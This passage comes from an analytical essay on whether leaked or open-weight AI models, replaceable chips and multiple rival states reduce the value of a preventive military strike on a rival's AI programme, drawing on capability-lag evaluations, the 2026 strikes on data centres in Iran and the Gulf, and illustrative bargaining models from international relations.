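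*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a blog post, reached a similar result with a different index. It found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model available by then was well ahead of both.

Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, because companies with closed models sometimes hold back their best ones and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lag depended on the choice of tests. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but it lagged by eight months on tests that CAISI chose in advance, some of which are not public. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 96 per cent. On an unpublished programming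 test, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

CAISI combines its test results much as examiners compare students who took different exams. It assigns each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. This puts very different tests on one scale, but the result depends on which tests CAISI includes.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI then had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the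 frontier, so AISI's range of four to seven months does not fully describe how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags.

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up on cyber. It cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders, that testers might have gotten better results from the open-weight models with more effort, and that the findings apply only to cyber. The findings also do not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

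In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap between American and Chinese AI had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot said that Kimi K3 still trailed the top American models.

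Cyber tests support Moonshot's assessment. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The two institutes call these results preliminary and do not convert them into a lag in months. Moonshot has since published the weights, TechInformed reports, so others can now run the model.

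The size of the gap therefore depends on the skill, and for a government worried about war, cyberattack matters more than web design. The figures are also a poor guide to secret models. A rival state may have better models than its companies publish, and the leading American companies may be holding back models better than those they sell. A state that had lost its own programme would lag by roughly the age of the best capability it could download. That lag would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research, because four months could then bring much more progress than they do today.

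### Does practical skill slow the spread?

People have long argued that dangerous technologies spread more slowly than their secrets do. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues, and cannot fully write down. The weapons designers they interviewed stressed how much their work depended on judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with detailed information about earlier bombs still needed years to build their own. They concluded that the world could lose part of the ability to make nuclear weapons if designers stopped practising and trained no successors.

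Model weights largely avoid this problem. A bomb design tells the recipient how to make something, and making it is where the skill comes in. Weights are the finished product. A recipient with suitable chips can get the same answers from them as the developer does, without learning how the developer trained the model. The model may even supply skills that its user lacks, since writing a working attack on a web browser is normally a job for specialists. (Epoch's Firefox test does not prove that a novice could do it, because skilled researchers ran the test.)

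Running a model well still takes some skill. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. The way Kimi K3 was hosted also limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run. These were minor obstacles for experts, but they might be harder for a government with no experience of large models. It would also need people who understood how to fit the model into military or industrial work.

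MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies much better to training methods. Engineers running a large training job must notice problems, guess the cause and decide whether to continue, and written instructions cannot cover every case. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge does not hold back an experienced competitor for long. Their success does not show that a newcomer could do the same with stolen documents, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have trained several generations of models and employ people who learned from each one. If the American companies' accusations are true, distillation may also have made up for some of the skill they lacked.

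A lack of tacit knowledge will therefore probably keep most newcomers from building frontier models, even when they can run leaked ones. It is much less of an obstacle for a state with an established AI industry, the kind of state most likely to be the target of a preventive war.

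## Can the attacked state get the capability back from others?

Suppose the leading state wrecks its rival's AI programme in a single attack. The rival will want the capability back, and other holders may have copies of much of what it lost. The value of the attack then depends on how long the rival takes to recover. For now, assume that the other holders pose no threat to the attacker and matter only as possible suppliers.

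### What a strike can destroy

An attacker can destroy data centres, chips and power supplies, and kill or scatter the people who work on AI. But it cannot reach weights and methods already held in other countries without attacking those countries too.

A recent strike on a small AI programme had both kinds of result. On 6 April 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike hit the computer centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (News, 2026) cites Iranian media as saying that the centre supported the country's national AI platform. *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران*, in the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, reports that the platform ran more than 20 language models, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Developers outside Iran had published those three,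 so Iran could get them again from any of thousands of computers abroad.

The university's own work was less safe. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said that the strike had destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) reports the university's president as saying that the centre had spent two years training models in Persian. If nobody kept copies elsewhere, the university will have to do that work again. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) quotes Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, as writing that the country's knowledge "is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". This is true of what the staff know and the published models, but not of data stored only in the building.

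It is unclear whether the attackers meant to set back Iran's AI work. The university's president believes they wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI. The United States and Israel say their campaign targeted Iran's military capabilities, and Western governments had already sanctioned the university over alleged military and nuclear work. The strike is therefore useful evidence of how bombing affects an AI programme, but it only weakly supports the claim that a state has already fought to stop one.

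### The value of delay

So far, we have assumed that keeping the monopoly is worth V = 100 to the leading state, a figure we can derive from yearly losses. Suppose the leading state would lose L = 5 each year that the rival has the capability, and discounts future losses at r = 0.05 a year. If, without a strike, the rival would acquire the capability now and keep it forever, the present value of the losses is L/r = 5/0.05 = 100. These numbers, like the strike's cost of C = 20, are illustrative.

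A successful strike spares the attacker the yearly loss until the rival recovers. Let the rival recover at a constant yearly rate H, which does the same job after the strike as λ does in Bas and Coe's model before it. The probability that the rival still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−Ht), and a loss avoided in t years' time counts for e^(−rt) as much as one avoided today. Adding up the losses avoided over all future years gives the value of the strike:

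∫₀^∞ L × e^(−rt) × e^(−Ht) dt = L/(r + H).

If the rival could never recover, H would be zero and the strike would be worth the full 100.

Now let H = 0.05 + 0.03k, where k is the number of outside holders who might supply the rival. The 0.05 is the rate at which the rival would recover on its own, and each possible supplier adds 0.03.

| Possible suppliers (k) | Recovery rate (H) | Average time to recovery | Value of the strike | Value after paying the cost of 20 |
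|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 years | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 9.1 years | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 years | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 4.3 years | 17.9 | −2.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 years | 12.5 | −7.5 |

With five possible suppliers, the attacker does equally well by striking or leaving the rival alone, and with six it does better to leave the rival alone. The first supplier lowers the value of the strike the most, from 50 to about 38, while the sixth lowers it by only about 2.

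Counting suppliers can mislead, because some are much more willing than others. One ally that would probably hand over the weights within a couple of years might add 0.5 to H. The strike would then be worth about 8, less than with ten reluctant holders. Ten holders that all obeyed the attacker's demand not to help would add nothing to H.

The break-even point also depends on how much the attacker fears the capability. The strike is worthwhile only if H is less than L/C − r. With a yearly loss of 5, the rival must take at least five years on average to recover. If the yearly loss were 20, a little over one year would be enough. A government convinced that its rival's AI was extremely dangerous might therefore attack to gain only a short delay.

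The attacker might also hope to use the delay to gain an advantage that the rival could never reverse. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the yearly loss starts as soon as the rival recovers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AGI does not let its first owner dominate everyone else, the states that lost the race may catch up in time. The same applies to a state that lost its data centres. The attacker has to believe both that AGI would be decisive and that it could build AGI before the rival recovered.

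If a single strike is not worthwhile, attacking again after each recovery is not worthwhile either. With five possible suppliers, the expected discounted number of later strikes is H/r = 4, so the whole campaign costs 5 × 20 = 100, which equals what it saves. With no suppliers, the campaign costs 40 and yields a larger net gain than a single strike. These figures assume that every strike costs the same, but a rival that has been attacked once will probably protect its next data centres better.

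### Falling back on published models

If a model's weights are public, the rival can recover the model almost at once. If it needs a month on average to find working computers and install a copy, H is 12, and destroying the rival's original copy is worth about 0.4 to the attacker.

The rival may never have published its best model, so a strike could deprive it of that model. If the lost model was at the frontier, the rival would fall back to the best open-weight models, which have recently lagged the frontier by roughly four to eight months. A rival that was already behind the best open-weight models would lose no quality by switching to one of them.

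Unlike an eight-month interruption, an eight-month lag may last until the rival has rebuilt its own programme, though the rival can avoid falling further behind by downloading newer models. Suppose the lag reduces the attacker's yearly loss from the rival by a tenth, or 0.5. Even if the rival never rebuilt, this saving would be worth only 0.5/0.05 = 10. For the attacker to break even on the strike, the lag would have to reduce the yearly loss by a fifth permanently.

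All this holds only if the rival still has enough computing power to run the models and enough staff to adapt them. Its lost model must also have been no better than the frontier models used to measure the lag. A secret programme a year ahead of every published model would lose much more. The lag should also be measured on the skills the attacker fears, where it may be longer than average.

Other developers must also keep publishing, which is doubtful if the rival is China. Chinese companies released several of the strongest recent open-weight models. A strike that stopped their work would leave the existing weights in circulation but cut off much of the supply of new ones. Unless American or other developers took over, the lag could grow by up to a month each month.

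### Why computing power might matter more than weights

The best reply to the argument from copying is that weights are useless without chips, and chips are scarce. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age and predicts that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. On this view, an attacker need not care who has the weights, because a state with an excellent model but only a few hundred chips can get only limited work from it.

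In the example, the rival needs both a model and the computing power to use it, so it recovers only once it has both. If the weights are public, H depends almost entirely on how fast the rival can replace its computers. A strike is worth 20 if that takes five years on average, about 9 if it takes two years, and about 5 if it takes one. So the reply is right in principle, and a strike can be worthwhile even when everyone has the weights, but only if the rival's computers stay out of action for a long time.

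Even then, copying reduces the benefit of a strike. Some dangerous uses, such as finding flaws in software, need little computing power. Suppose these uses account for 1 of the 5 that the attacker loses each year, and the rival can resume them at once with a downloaded model. Putting the rival's large data centres out of action for an average of five years then saves only 4/(0.05 + 0.20) = 16, which is less than the strike costs.

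How much the rival has to replace depends on what kind of model it wants to train. An AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the cooling, the 2,800 chips that could train a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro in 100 days would cost about $200 million to replace, along with their buildings. The 145,000 needed for a model like Grok 4 would cost about $10 billion. Many governments could afford the first sum and a major power could afford the second, but finding a seller would be harder than finding the money.

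### How long have damaged data centres stayed out of action?

The war with Iran has provided the first good evidence on this. At the beginning of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters described the UAE strike as the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. AWS warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

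In April, damage to a second group of facilities took all AWS services in Bahrain offline. More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Hindustan Times reports that AWS had restored five in each. On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centres designed to fail independently). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE as unrestored.

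The outages have therefore lasted more than seven months, with no end date. That is longer than the usual lag of open-weight models, which supports the view that computers are harder to replace than weights, but it is far short of the five years in the example. If the attacked state took one to two years to restore its computing power, the strike would be worth about 5 to 9, well below its cost of 20.

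AWS may be a poor guide to how fast a government could rebuild. Its engineers had to work during a war, with further attacks on Bahrain in March and April. Volny.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* also cites the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to ship. AWS could meanwhile serve many of its customers from data centres in other countries, so it had less reason to hurry than a state that had lost its only large data centres. On the other hand, AWS can buy as many advanced chips as its suppliers will sell it, and the facilities it lost were ordinary cloud data centres, which are usually much smaller and cheaper than AI data centres.

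Iran's own losses provide less evidence about timing. In March, a strike hit the data centre of the state-owned Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces, according to The Jerusalem Post. A suspected cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before, so it is hard to tell how much of the later trouble the strike caused. Satellite images still showed the damage at Sharif University on 12 June, more than two months after the attack. The university's president put its losses in the war at about $53 million, Al Jazeera reports. In late November, *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, announced that the university had opened a centre for AI in the energy industry. The university's researchers are evidently still working on AI, but the new centre does not prove that the old platform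 is running again.

### Can the rival buy new chips?

Export controls could make rebuilding take much longer. Even friendly countries need American permission to buy the best chips. A rule published in July 2026 lets the UAE's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that no competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approval. If the United States were the attacker, it could refuse to sell chips to the defeated rival and press its allies to do the same.

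Iran's experience suggests how controls and strikes could work together. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that Iran's AI infrastructure had a capacity of about ten petaflops, or 10¹⁶ operations per second, before the strike. Twenty-five Nvidia H200 chips could match that if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The government had hoped to reach 300 to 400 petaflops in 2026. Iran was able to run Chinese and American models despite years of sanctions, but it had very few chips to run them on, and the platform was close to its limit by January. Sanctions are probably not the only reason for the shortage, since Iran also needed its money and electricity for other things.

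A stock that small would also be easy to replace, since the rival could buy three or four servers through a middleman. A rival with hundreds of thousands of chips could not replace them that way. If it had collected them over several years under export controls, it might need several years to do so again, and a strike would then cause a delay close to the five years that justify it in the example. Destroying computing power makes the most sense in this case, even though the weights have leaked.

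But a rival that makes its own chips can replace the destroyed ones without anyone's permission. The attacker would have to stop that production as well, which would mean a larger war and a higher C. Replacement chips would also usually be newer and faster, so the rival could regain its old computing power with fewer of them.

### Could it rent computing power abroad?

A state that has lost its data centres can also use someone else's. After the strikes in the Gulf, most AWS customers resumed work in other regions, from backups or by other means, while the damaged computers were still out of service. Volny.cz reports that Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its services overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. The UAE, which normally requires companies to keep certain data in the country, let some move it abroad.

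Governments and companies in the Gulf are now preparing for this. In *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (The National, 2026), an Oracle executive said customers were asking about a "digital embassy", which lets a country under threat move its cloud services to another state and keep its authority over them. He said this was already feasible but complex, and that regulators would have to approve it for customers such as banks. (Oracle sells cloud services and benefits from the demand.) Core42 already has computing power in the United States and is expanding one site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 60 megawatts can power about 43,000 chips, many more than it takes to train a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro in a few months.

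Banks and delivery apps are much easier to move than a national AI programme. Moving a few services takes only a little spare capacity, but a major power might suddenly need hundreds of thousands of chips that other customers were already using. It would also need a reliable international connection, which Iran lost for periods before the strike. During those periods, many organisations that had relied on foreign services turned to the platform at Sharif University because it could run on a domestic network. No struck state appears to have publicly moved its main AI programme to rented computers abroad.

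The owner of rented computers can also switch them off. An enemy of the United States could hardly rely on American cloud companies, so it would need a host that had plenty of chips and was willing to anger the attacker. The attacker could threaten that host. EnterpriseAM reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament made a similar threat, warning governments in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of helping Iran's enemies. If the host refused to give in, the attacker would have to choose between letting its defeated rival recover and confronting a second state.

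## Does stopping one rival stop the power shift when others hold the capability too?

Even if a strike does lasting damage and the target never recovers by copying from others, other actors still have the capability or may soon acquire it. The attacker's gain then depends on what it feared. If it wanted to stay the only state with the capability, it loses that position no matter who acquires it next. If it feared what one hostile government would do, it may not mind who else has the capability. If stopping the rival takes a full war, the attacker may weaken itself so much that countries outside the war gain the most.

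### A monopoly that anyone can end

In this example, the leading state has n rivals, all trying to acquire the capability. It keeps its monopoly, worth V = 100, only if they all fail. The target has a 90 per cent chance of success if left alone and a 10 per cent chance after a strike. Each of the other rivals succeeds with probability q = 0.2, independently of the rest. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

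Without a strike, the monopoly survives with probability 0.1 × (1 − q)^(n−1). A strike raises the 0.1 to 0.9. Since the strike costs C = 20, the attacker's expected gain is

0.8(1 − q)^(n−1)V − C.

| Rivals, including the target (n) | Chance that all the others fail | Expected gain from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 21 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.21 | −3 |

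A strike does as much damage to its target when there are eight rivals as when there is one, but it is worth less with eight because another rival will probably end the monopoly anyway.

To break even, the attacker needs a 25 per cent chance that all the other rivals fail, because 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 20. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance of success, the strike is worthwhile with up to 14 rivals, including the target. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the attacker only breaks even with three. Strong rivals therefore matter much more than weak ones. One with a 75 per cent chance of success reduces the strike's expected benefit about as much as six with a 20 per cent chance each.

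If another effective holder already has the capability, no monopoly is left to save, so the attacker loses 20 and gains nothing by striking. A state with leaked weights and a few hundred chips could end a monopoly on finding software flaws, though it would not threaten one on running millions of AI engineers. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, a monopoly on any given level of cyber ability may last less than a year, whatever happens to the main rival.

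The same reasoning applies to a government that worries about misuse by anyone. If it fears that some group will use an AI model to make a biological weapon, disarming one holder helps only to the extent that the other holders would not misuse the model or pass it on.

A monopoly may also lose its value gradually as more actors gain the capability. Suppose that all holders share the 100 equally, and that a strike always works but leaves the leading state 20 worse off. With one other holder, the leading state has 50. Removing that holder raises its share to 100, a net gain of 30. With two others, it has 33, and removing one raises its share to 50. That increase of 17 is less than the 20 it loses by striking. In this version, the leading state should attack only if its target is the sole other holder.

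### Leaks that reach everyone at once

Rivals do not always succeed or fail independently, because several may rely on the same leak. If a developer publishes its weights, or a thief posts them online, every rival with enough computing power can use them. Let g be the chance of such a leak, and suppose that the other rivals have no other way to succeed. The gain from the strike is then

0.8(1 − g)V − C,

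which is positive only while g is below 0.75. It makes no difference whether the leak would supply one other rival or fifty.

A government could be too pessimistic about a strike if it treats other rivals' chances of success as independent when they all depend on the same leak. If seven other rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 79 per cent, and the strike loses 3. If all seven depend on a single leak with a 20 per cent chance of happening, the strike gains 44.

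In practice, rivals can probably both wait for a leak and do their own research. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a common leak, and each of the other rivals has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding without it, the strike is worthwhile with up to seven rivals, half as many as if there were no chance of a leak.

The source of the leak also matters. If the others can copy only from the target, stopping the target stops them too, and the strike's gain is 60 however many others there are. This might happen if the target were the only developer likely to publish the weights. If the leak would come from the attacker's own laboratories, better security would help protect the monopoly but would also make war more attractive. Cutting the chance of a leak from 50 to 25 per cent raises the strike's gain from 20 to 40.

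The strike may cause a leak. A government under attack might publish its model weights to deny the attacker a monopoly, or its engineers might take their knowledge abroad. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such a leak, and that it would be enough for another rival to succeed. If each of the other rivals again has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the strike would be worthwhile with at most three rivals instead of seven.

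### Attacking every holder

If stopping one holder is not enough, the attacker could try to stop them all. Suppose each strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and every holder would otherwise keep the capability. Every strike must succeed, because one surviving holder would end the monopoly.

| Holders attacked | Chance that every strike succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 70 |
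| 2 | 0.81 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −14 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −41 |

Five strikes cost 100, the full value of the monopoly, and there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one fails.

Even these figures are too favorable to the attacker. The attacker could not be sure it knew every holder, because a thief might have made further copies. Later strikes could also bring heavier losses than the first, because the remaining holders would have had a warning. The figures leave out both problems. One hostile state may also contain several holders. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each have their own models and engineers, so an attack meant to stop Chinese AI would have to stop all three, along with their competitors.

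Some holders would be firms or public repositories in friendly countries, which the attacker could hardly bomb. It could instead ask their governments to require the holders to secure or delete the weights. Suppose that four of the five holders are friendly, that each has a 90 per cent chance of complying fully, and that persuading each one costs 2. Persuading all four and striking the hostile holder once would cost 28 and give the monopoly the same 59 per cent chance of surviving, for a gain of 31. A strike could therefore make sense as part of a wider effort to contain the capability. But persuasion would no longer contain it once someone had published the weights.

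### A threat from one rival in particular

The number of holders matters much less to a state that fears one government's intentions. A state might expect a hostile neighbour to use AI-designed weapons to seize disputed territory, while a distant ally with the same weapons would pose no such threat. If the whole 100 depends on what the neighbour does, the strike gains 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, however many others have the capability. Governments already make this distinction with nuclear weapons. The United States worries far more about North Korea's than about Britain's, although Britain has more of them.

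*More Dangerous than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) builds a similar distinction into a model of war. Three states dispute a policy, represented by a point on a line, and each loses more the further the outcome is from its favourite point. Two states with nearly the same favourite point are effectively allies, because either would be content for the other to win. Such a state has little reason to fear that a like-minded government will acquire AI.

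Most governments would probably fear both the spread of AI and what a particular rival would do with it. Suppose the leading state loses part of the 100 if anyone else succeeds, and the rest only if the target does. When many others are likely to succeed, a strike can save little except the part that depends on the target, but it is still worthwhile if that part exceeds 25. Disagreement about whether leaks make preventive war pointless may therefore come from disagreement about how much of the danger comes from one government.

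Leaks weaken the motive to preserve a monopoly more than they weaken other motives for preventive war, so they should reduce the risk of war in the scenario that Burdette and Demelash find most worrying. Leaks do less to reassure a state that fears what a particular government would do with AI.

A particular rival can still be less threatening when others hold the capability, because the state that fears it may get the capability from them too. In the example of dividing 100, if the declining state could download a model nearly as good as its rival's, its chance of winning might fall to 0.5 instead of 0.3, leaving room for a settlement. But the download would not help much if the rival had far more chips for running its own model.

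### A war that leaves bystanders stronger

A limited strike might cost the attacker no more than 20. A war against a major power would also leave the attacker weaker relative to every country that stayed out. If two states have 40 units of power each, and a war takes 15 from the attacker and 25 from the target, the attacker ends up ahead of the target by 25 to 15. But a third state that also had 40 units and stayed out of the war is now much stronger than the attacker. An attacker that started with 80 units would still have 65 and remain the strongest of the three.

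The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that this kind of superiority has mattered in practice. In his theory, the state most likely to start a major war is militarily dominant but expects to decline. When there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack if it is roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even if it is weaker. When there are several, it is likely to attack only if it is significantly stronger than each of the others.

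Copeland's examples of wars between two roughly equal powers are Sparta against Athens, Carthage against Rome, and France against the Habsburgs. For systems with several great powers, he cites estimates that Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined in 1914, and nearly twice as strong as Britain and France together in 1939–40. Some scholars instead add up the strength of each side's allies, and conclude that major wars happen when the two blocs are about equal. With so few major wars, it is hard to tell which account is better.

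If AI power remains concentrated in the United States and China, a conflict over AI would look more like Copeland's case of two great powers, and a declining state might attack without being much stronger than its rival. If several other countries become effective holders, the attacker would need a larger lead. Leaked weights alone would not make that many countries effective holders, since few could use the weights on the scale required.

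Bystanders also matter when the attacker fears only one rival. Suppose each effective holder outside the war gains enough ground to reduce the value of attacking by 10. Attacking is then worth 60 with no bystanders, 30 with three, and nothing with six.

A bystander may take over part of what the target loses. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* compares three periods with three great powers each, one among the successors of Alexander the Great and two in Chinese history. The two weaker powers tended to ally against the strongest, and when one power collapsed, the other two had a strong interest in seizing as many of its resources as they could. These wars were mainly about land and people, but a bystander could also take resources from an AI programme. For example, a third country might hire the target's engineers after the attacker destroys its data centres.

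Sparta's war with Athens is the standard example of a war caused by fear of a rising power. The Strategy Bridge's *The Thucydides Fallacy* objects that comparisons between that war and today's US-China rivalry leave out Persia and Macedon. Sparta won in 404 BC with the help of Persian money. In 338 BC, Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes and became the dominant power in Greece. Several other wars came in between, so Macedon's rise was not simply a result of Sparta's decision to fight. Copeland treats Sparta and Athens as the only two great powers of their time, a classification that depends on leaving Persia out.

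States that expect to gain from a war between others have a reason to let them fight it. This can happen only when there are at least three powers. With only two, the political scientist John Mearsheimer writes, "there is no third party to catch the buck" (quoted in E-International Relations).

### When other states can join in

Other holders of the capability may join the war, deter it or refuse to accept a settlement. Several bargaining models cover disputes between three or more states, but in none of the five below can one state copy a capability from another. Technology can spread in Bas and Coe's model, but that model has only two states.

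Gallop finds that three states may go to war even if they know everything about one another and always keep their promises. Adding a third state gives each state another country to attack, which makes it harder to find a policy that all three prefer to fighting. In one of his examples, three equally strong states want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and war would lower their payoffs by 0.125, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The state that wants 0 would rather fight the moderate state than accept a policy above 0.375, as long as the state that wants 1 stays out. But the state that wants 1 would rather fight the state that wants 0 than accept anything below 0.4, so no policy satisfies both states.

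A third state can also prevent this war. In the same example, the state that wants 1 would join a war between the other two. Knowing this, the state that wants 0 will accept any policy up to 0.625, and the three can settle. If the potential joiner is too weak, or the states' preferences are too far apart, the threat of its joining fails and all three fight.

Gallop ran his model with almost 6.9 million combinations of strengths, costs and preferences. About 1 per cent ended in war, but none would have with only two states. War was generally more common when the states' preferences were further apart. He also cites historical data in which 15 per cent of military disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2 per cent of those with two. Serious disputes may attract more states, so the extra participants may not have caused the wars.

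The result depends on what the states are arguing about. Gallop proves that if they are dividing a good, some division is always better than war for all three. Krainin, in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, also finds that three fully informed states always avoid war when nothing changes over time. In a dispute over AI, states could divide chips or the income from AI, but a rule on whether anyone may build superintelligence would apply to them all. A dispute over such a rule would be closer to Gallop's model, and a compromise that satisfied two holders might still be unacceptable to a third.

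An attack on one rival can also change the odds against another. Nakao (2020), in *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, studies a central state with one enemy to the west and another to the east. Suppose the central state has a 50 per cent chance of beating its eastern enemy now, but would have an 80 per cent chance after winning in the west and a 20 per cent chance after losing there. If it has a 75 per cent chance of winning in the west, fighting there first raises its average chance in the east to 65 per cent.

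The eastern enemy can foresee this. If it waits for the western war to end, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 per cent on average, so it does better to join immediately. Nakao suggests that Russia turned against Napoleon for this reason while his forces were tied down in Spain and Portugal. Similarly, a strike on one AI programme might draw in another holder of the capability that expected to be attacked next, and the attacker would then have to fight a much larger war.

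The central state might also start the western war to improve its position in the east. Suppose the eastern dispute is worth 100 and the two sides would lose 10 in total by fighting in the west. In a simplified version of Nakao's model, the central state attacks if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the western war will end before the eastern enemy is ready. Germany's plan in 1914 to defeat France before Russia could mobilise followed this logic. A strike that frees the attacker to deal with the next AI rival could therefore be worth more than the formula for a monopoly suggests. But removing one rival makes less difference when there are many others.

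Trade may affect whether other countries join a war. Ruggiero, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, used data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 to estimate how economic ties and differences in power affect the incentives to fight. He finds that economic ties discourage third parties from joining, which makes wars smaller but attacks more common, because attackers have less to fear from intervention. His estimates suggest that China is becoming less willing to fight over Taiwan, since it is more likely to face American opposition and less likely to get Russian support.

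Having more holders does not necessarily lower the risk of war. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose strength changes partly at random and partly with how much they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. If they are less patient, peace is easier to keep when they are equally strong, or when something preserves the existing inequalities. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect. Leaks could make peace easier to keep by making countries more equal, or harder to keep by upsetting inequalities that had been stable.

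A state that gains little from attacking one rival could seek a deal instead. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that two fully informed states never fight over a power shift if they can bargain over the sources of power. The rising state can give up enough ships, troops or territory now to make its promises credible later. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies in this way. Chadefaux notes that a state can't usually give up knowledge, but he thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge produces military power mainly in combination with material resources. This also holds for model weights, so a limit on AI chips might serve the same purpose as the naval limits.

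A third state can spoil a deal in which a rising state disarms to reassure a declining neighbour, because disarming also weakens the rising state against the third state. Suppose that a rising state that disarmed enough to satisfy its neighbour would then have a 70 per cent chance of losing a war against the third state. If it fought the neighbour instead, it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning and taking the neighbour's territory, which would reduce its chance of losing to the third state to 40 per cent. If it lost to the neighbour, that chance would be 90 per cent. Overall, fighting the neighbour would leave it with a 50 per cent chance of losing to the third state, 20 percentage points lower than if it disarmed. In Chadefaux's model, ignoring discounting, the rising state would choose war if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth less than about a fifth of the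 territory at stake.

Chadefaux finds that war becomes possible under a wider range of conditions as the number of neighbours increases, because a concession to one weakens the rising state against all the others. He leaves out alliances, which might change the result. A state that agreed to limit its AI chips would fall behind every other effective holder, so it would probably refuse unless they accepted limits too. The spread of AI could therefore make a deal with one rival harder to reach, even as it reduces the gain from attacking that rival.

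## Who would bear the cost of a strike that benefits many?

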